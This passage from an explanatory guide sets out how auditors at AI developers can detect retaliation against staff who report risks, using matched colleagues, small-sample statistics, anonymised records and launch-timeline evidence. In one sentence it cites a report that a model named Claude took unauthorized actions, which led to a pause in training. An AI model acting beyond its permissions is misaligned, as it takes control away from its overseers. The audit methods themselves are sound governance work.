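To look for retaliation, an auditor can compare people who reported with similar colleagues who didn't. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a comparison of this kind at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the military. GAO's *Actions Needed to Address Employee Misconduct Process and Ensure Accountability* (2018) gives the share of staff who suffered a serious disciplinary action:

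| | Year before the report | Year of the report | Year after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who reported wrongdoing under their own names | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Rest of the VA | 1% | 1% | 1% |

According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, a serious action meant removal, demotion or a suspension of more than 14 days, and two-thirds of the people who reported later left the department. Federal News Network's *VA whistleblowers 10 times more likely to receive discipline over their colleagues* puts the group at roughly 130 people, so the 10% is about 13 people.

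The comparison is useful because it includes figures for the year before people reported. If they had always been difficult employees, managers should have disciplined them at a similar rate that year, so this doesn't easily explain the increase from 2% to 10%. But some people may have reported because they could see a dismissal coming and wanted legal protection, as Stubben and Welch suggest can happen with company hotlines. GAO concluded only that retaliation may have occurred, and its sample doesn't represent everyone at the VA who reported.

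Disciplinary records also leave out informal retaliation. Six VA whistleblowers told GAO that managers had taken untraceable actions against them, such as denying them the computer equipment they needed to work. An AI developer might have better evidence of such actions, because its systems probably record who has the computing power and model access that researchers need. If someone's share of computing power fell by half in the week after they made a report, the auditor could find the date of the change and ask for the reason.

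Records can be too incomplete to trust. GAO estimated that the VA couldn't account for about 1,800 of its 23,622 files on disciplinary cases that affected pay or leave. GAO's *VA Should Assess Data and Monitor Settlement Agreements to Better Ensure Protections* (2025) found 90 settlements of retaliation complaints over five years in one agency's data and 30 in another's for the same period. An auditor at a developer should build the list of people who reported from several sources, including the hotline, the legal department, human resources and the staff themselves.

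For each person on the list, the auditor picks several colleagues with the same kind of job, seniority, length of service and previous performance rating. The auditor should pick them before looking at what happened to anyone, because knowing the outcomes would make it easy to choose colleagues who make the company look good or bad. The auditor then compares changes in reviews, pay, projects and access, and counts departures, starting from the day the manager learned of the report.

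### Small numbers

Most developers will have few people to compare. Suppose 12 people reported a risk last year and four of them have since left. Among similar colleagues, 10% left, so the auditor would have expected about one departure. The chance of each possible number of departures, if reporting made no difference, comes from the binomial formula. For none, one, two and three departures, the chances are 28.2%, 37.7%, 23.0% and 8.5%. Four or more would therefore happen about 2.6% of the time:

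1 − (0.282 + 0.377 + 0.230 + 0.085) = 0.026.

| Departures among 12 people | Chance of at least this many if reporting makes no difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 2.6% |

Two departures would not be evidence of retaliation, even though the rate is 17% against 10%. Four would justify a close look at each case. The 2.6% is how often luck alone would produce such a result at a company where reporting made no difference, not the chance that the company is innocent.

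An auditor who checks more outcomes is more likely to get a false alarm. With five independent outcomes, each tested at the same 2.6% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 12%. The auditor should choose the main outcome in advance and treat the others as leads to follow up.

The opposite mistake, missing real retaliation, is more likely. If retaliation triples the rate of departure from 10% to 30%, four or more of the 12 would leave only 51% of the time, so an auditor who waited for four departures would miss serious retaliation in about half of such companies. Combining several years of reports would help, provided the company's managers and policies hadn't changed much.

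### Other reasons why people leave

Even a large difference may have a cause other than retaliation. The US military has much more data than any AI developer and still can't determine the cause. GAO found that service members who reported unwanted sexual behaviour left at substantially higher rates than other active-duty members from 2015 to 2021, but gaps in the records made it hard to determine whether the experience had contributed. The harm itself may drive people out. Air Force Times' *Sexual assault survivors are twice as likely to leave the military voluntarily* (2021) describes a study in which survivors left at twice the usual rate during the 28 months after an assault.

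Someone at an AI developer who thinks the company is reckless may be more likely both to report a risk and to resign. A better comparison would be between staff who reported a problem and staff who saw the same problem but didn't report it, such as the other two people who opened Mara's transcripts. There will seldom be enough such people for statistics, but the auditor can compare what happened to each person.

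Selection can also hide retaliation. If only famous researchers with offers from rival companies dare to report, managers may treat them carefully, and the records will show no retaliation. The people a manager could easily punish will have kept quiet, so they are in the comparison group. So is anyone who raised a concern only in conversation, unless the auditor learned of it in an interview.

### Keeping names out of the comparison

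The comparison is meant to protect people who file reports, but it can also reveal who they are. If an auditor requests only the personnel files of the 12 people who filed reports, human resources will know who they are. The auditor should instead request the records of a whole department, or of 150 people who include the 12. Someone outside the company can then link the list of reports to the personnel data and replace the names with codes.

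The auditor must leave out anonymous reporters, because identifying them would break the company's promise of anonymity. The comparison therefore covers only people who felt safe enough to give their names. As with survey comments, the published result should omit details that could identify someone.

### Signs of time pressure and competition

Companies plan their launches in writing, so time pressure leaves more evidence than fear does. For each major release, an auditor can put the relevant documents in date order and look for the following signs:

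| Record | What to compare | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test plans and system logs | Planned and actual days of testing, and any tests that staff skipped | Automation made the tests faster |
| Earlier versions of the release criteria | Changes made after results came in | The first criteria were wrong |
| Notes of launch meetings | Objections, who overruled them and the reasons given | Someone answered the objection with evidence |
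| Bonus rules | Whether pay depends on the launch date | The rule doesn't apply to people who test models |
| Dates of reports | The number before launches and at other times | Staff had already found most of the faults |

The length of testing is the simplest to check. An auditor could use test logs to confirm or refute the anonymous accounts of shortened testing at OpenAI. The logs record when each test started and ended, whereas people recalling a stressful month may exaggerate. The auditor should count completed tests as well as days, because a team with better tools can do more in a week than it used to do in a month.

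Late changes to the release criteria need more judgment. Suppose Mara's company repeats its biological-weapons test and the model scores 55%, which is over the 50% threshold for extra safeguards. The next day, somebody raises the threshold to 60%. There may be a good argument for 60%, but the auditor should ask why nobody made it before the result came in.

Companies also set conditions for resuming work, and an auditor can check these in the same way. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions reassigned teams that had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. The auditor would want to see the criteria from the first day, any changes made before the teams returned, and the evidence that each team had met them.

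Auditors may learn more from what an overruled employee does at the next launch than from the overruling itself. The overruling doesn't prove that staff are deterred, since the employee did object and managers are sometimes right to go ahead. Suppose three evaluators objected to a release in March, managers overruled them without giving reasons, and none of them raised anything before the July release. They may have decided that objecting was futile, or they may have had nothing to object to, so the auditor needs to look at the July test results before drawing a conclusion.

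Bonus rules are easy to read and can create strong social pressure not to report. Suppose each member of a ten-person team gets $20,000 if a model launches by the end of June. Someone whose report delays the launch until July loses $20,000 and costs their nine colleagues $180,000 in total. This can deter reporting even if no manager threatens anyone. The auditor can note the rule as a deterrent without proving that it has silenced someone, as with a bad clause in a contract.

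The auditor can look for the effect of competition by adding rivals' releases to the timeline. If a company moved a launch two weeks earlier the day after a rival's announcement, and the meeting notes record the rival as the reason, then competition shortened the schedule. Messages about the decision might also show whether managers told staff to stop raising problems.

### When reports fall before a launch

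If deadlines discourage reporting, there should be fewer reports just before a launch, but there are usually too few reports to tell. A developer that receives 28 reports a year and has three major launches would expect only 1.6 reports in total from the final week before each launch, and would receive none about 20% of the time by chance. Counting the last four weeks before each launch raises the expected total to 6.5, and two or fewer reports would then occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

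An unusual fall in reports before a launch can have causes other than staff keeping quiet. By the last week, staff may have already found and reported most of the faults. They may be raising problems in daily launch meetings, where decisions are faster and nobody fills in a form. Or they may be too busy to write reports until the launch is over. The auditor can test this last explanation by comparing the date each fault appeared with the date it was reported. If many reports filed in the week after a launch describe faults that staff saw the week before, staff delayed their reports until it was too late to affect the release.

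The capture rate gives a fairer comparison because it accounts for how many faults there were. Suppose 20 of the auditors' 60 events happened in the weeks before launches and staff reported three of them (15%), while at other times they reported 12 out of 40 (30%). The lower rate before launches would be consistent with deadlines discouraging reporting, but with so few events the difference could easily be chance. The 17 unreported events before launches are more useful than the percentages, because auditors can find out who saw each one and ask them privately why they didn't report it.
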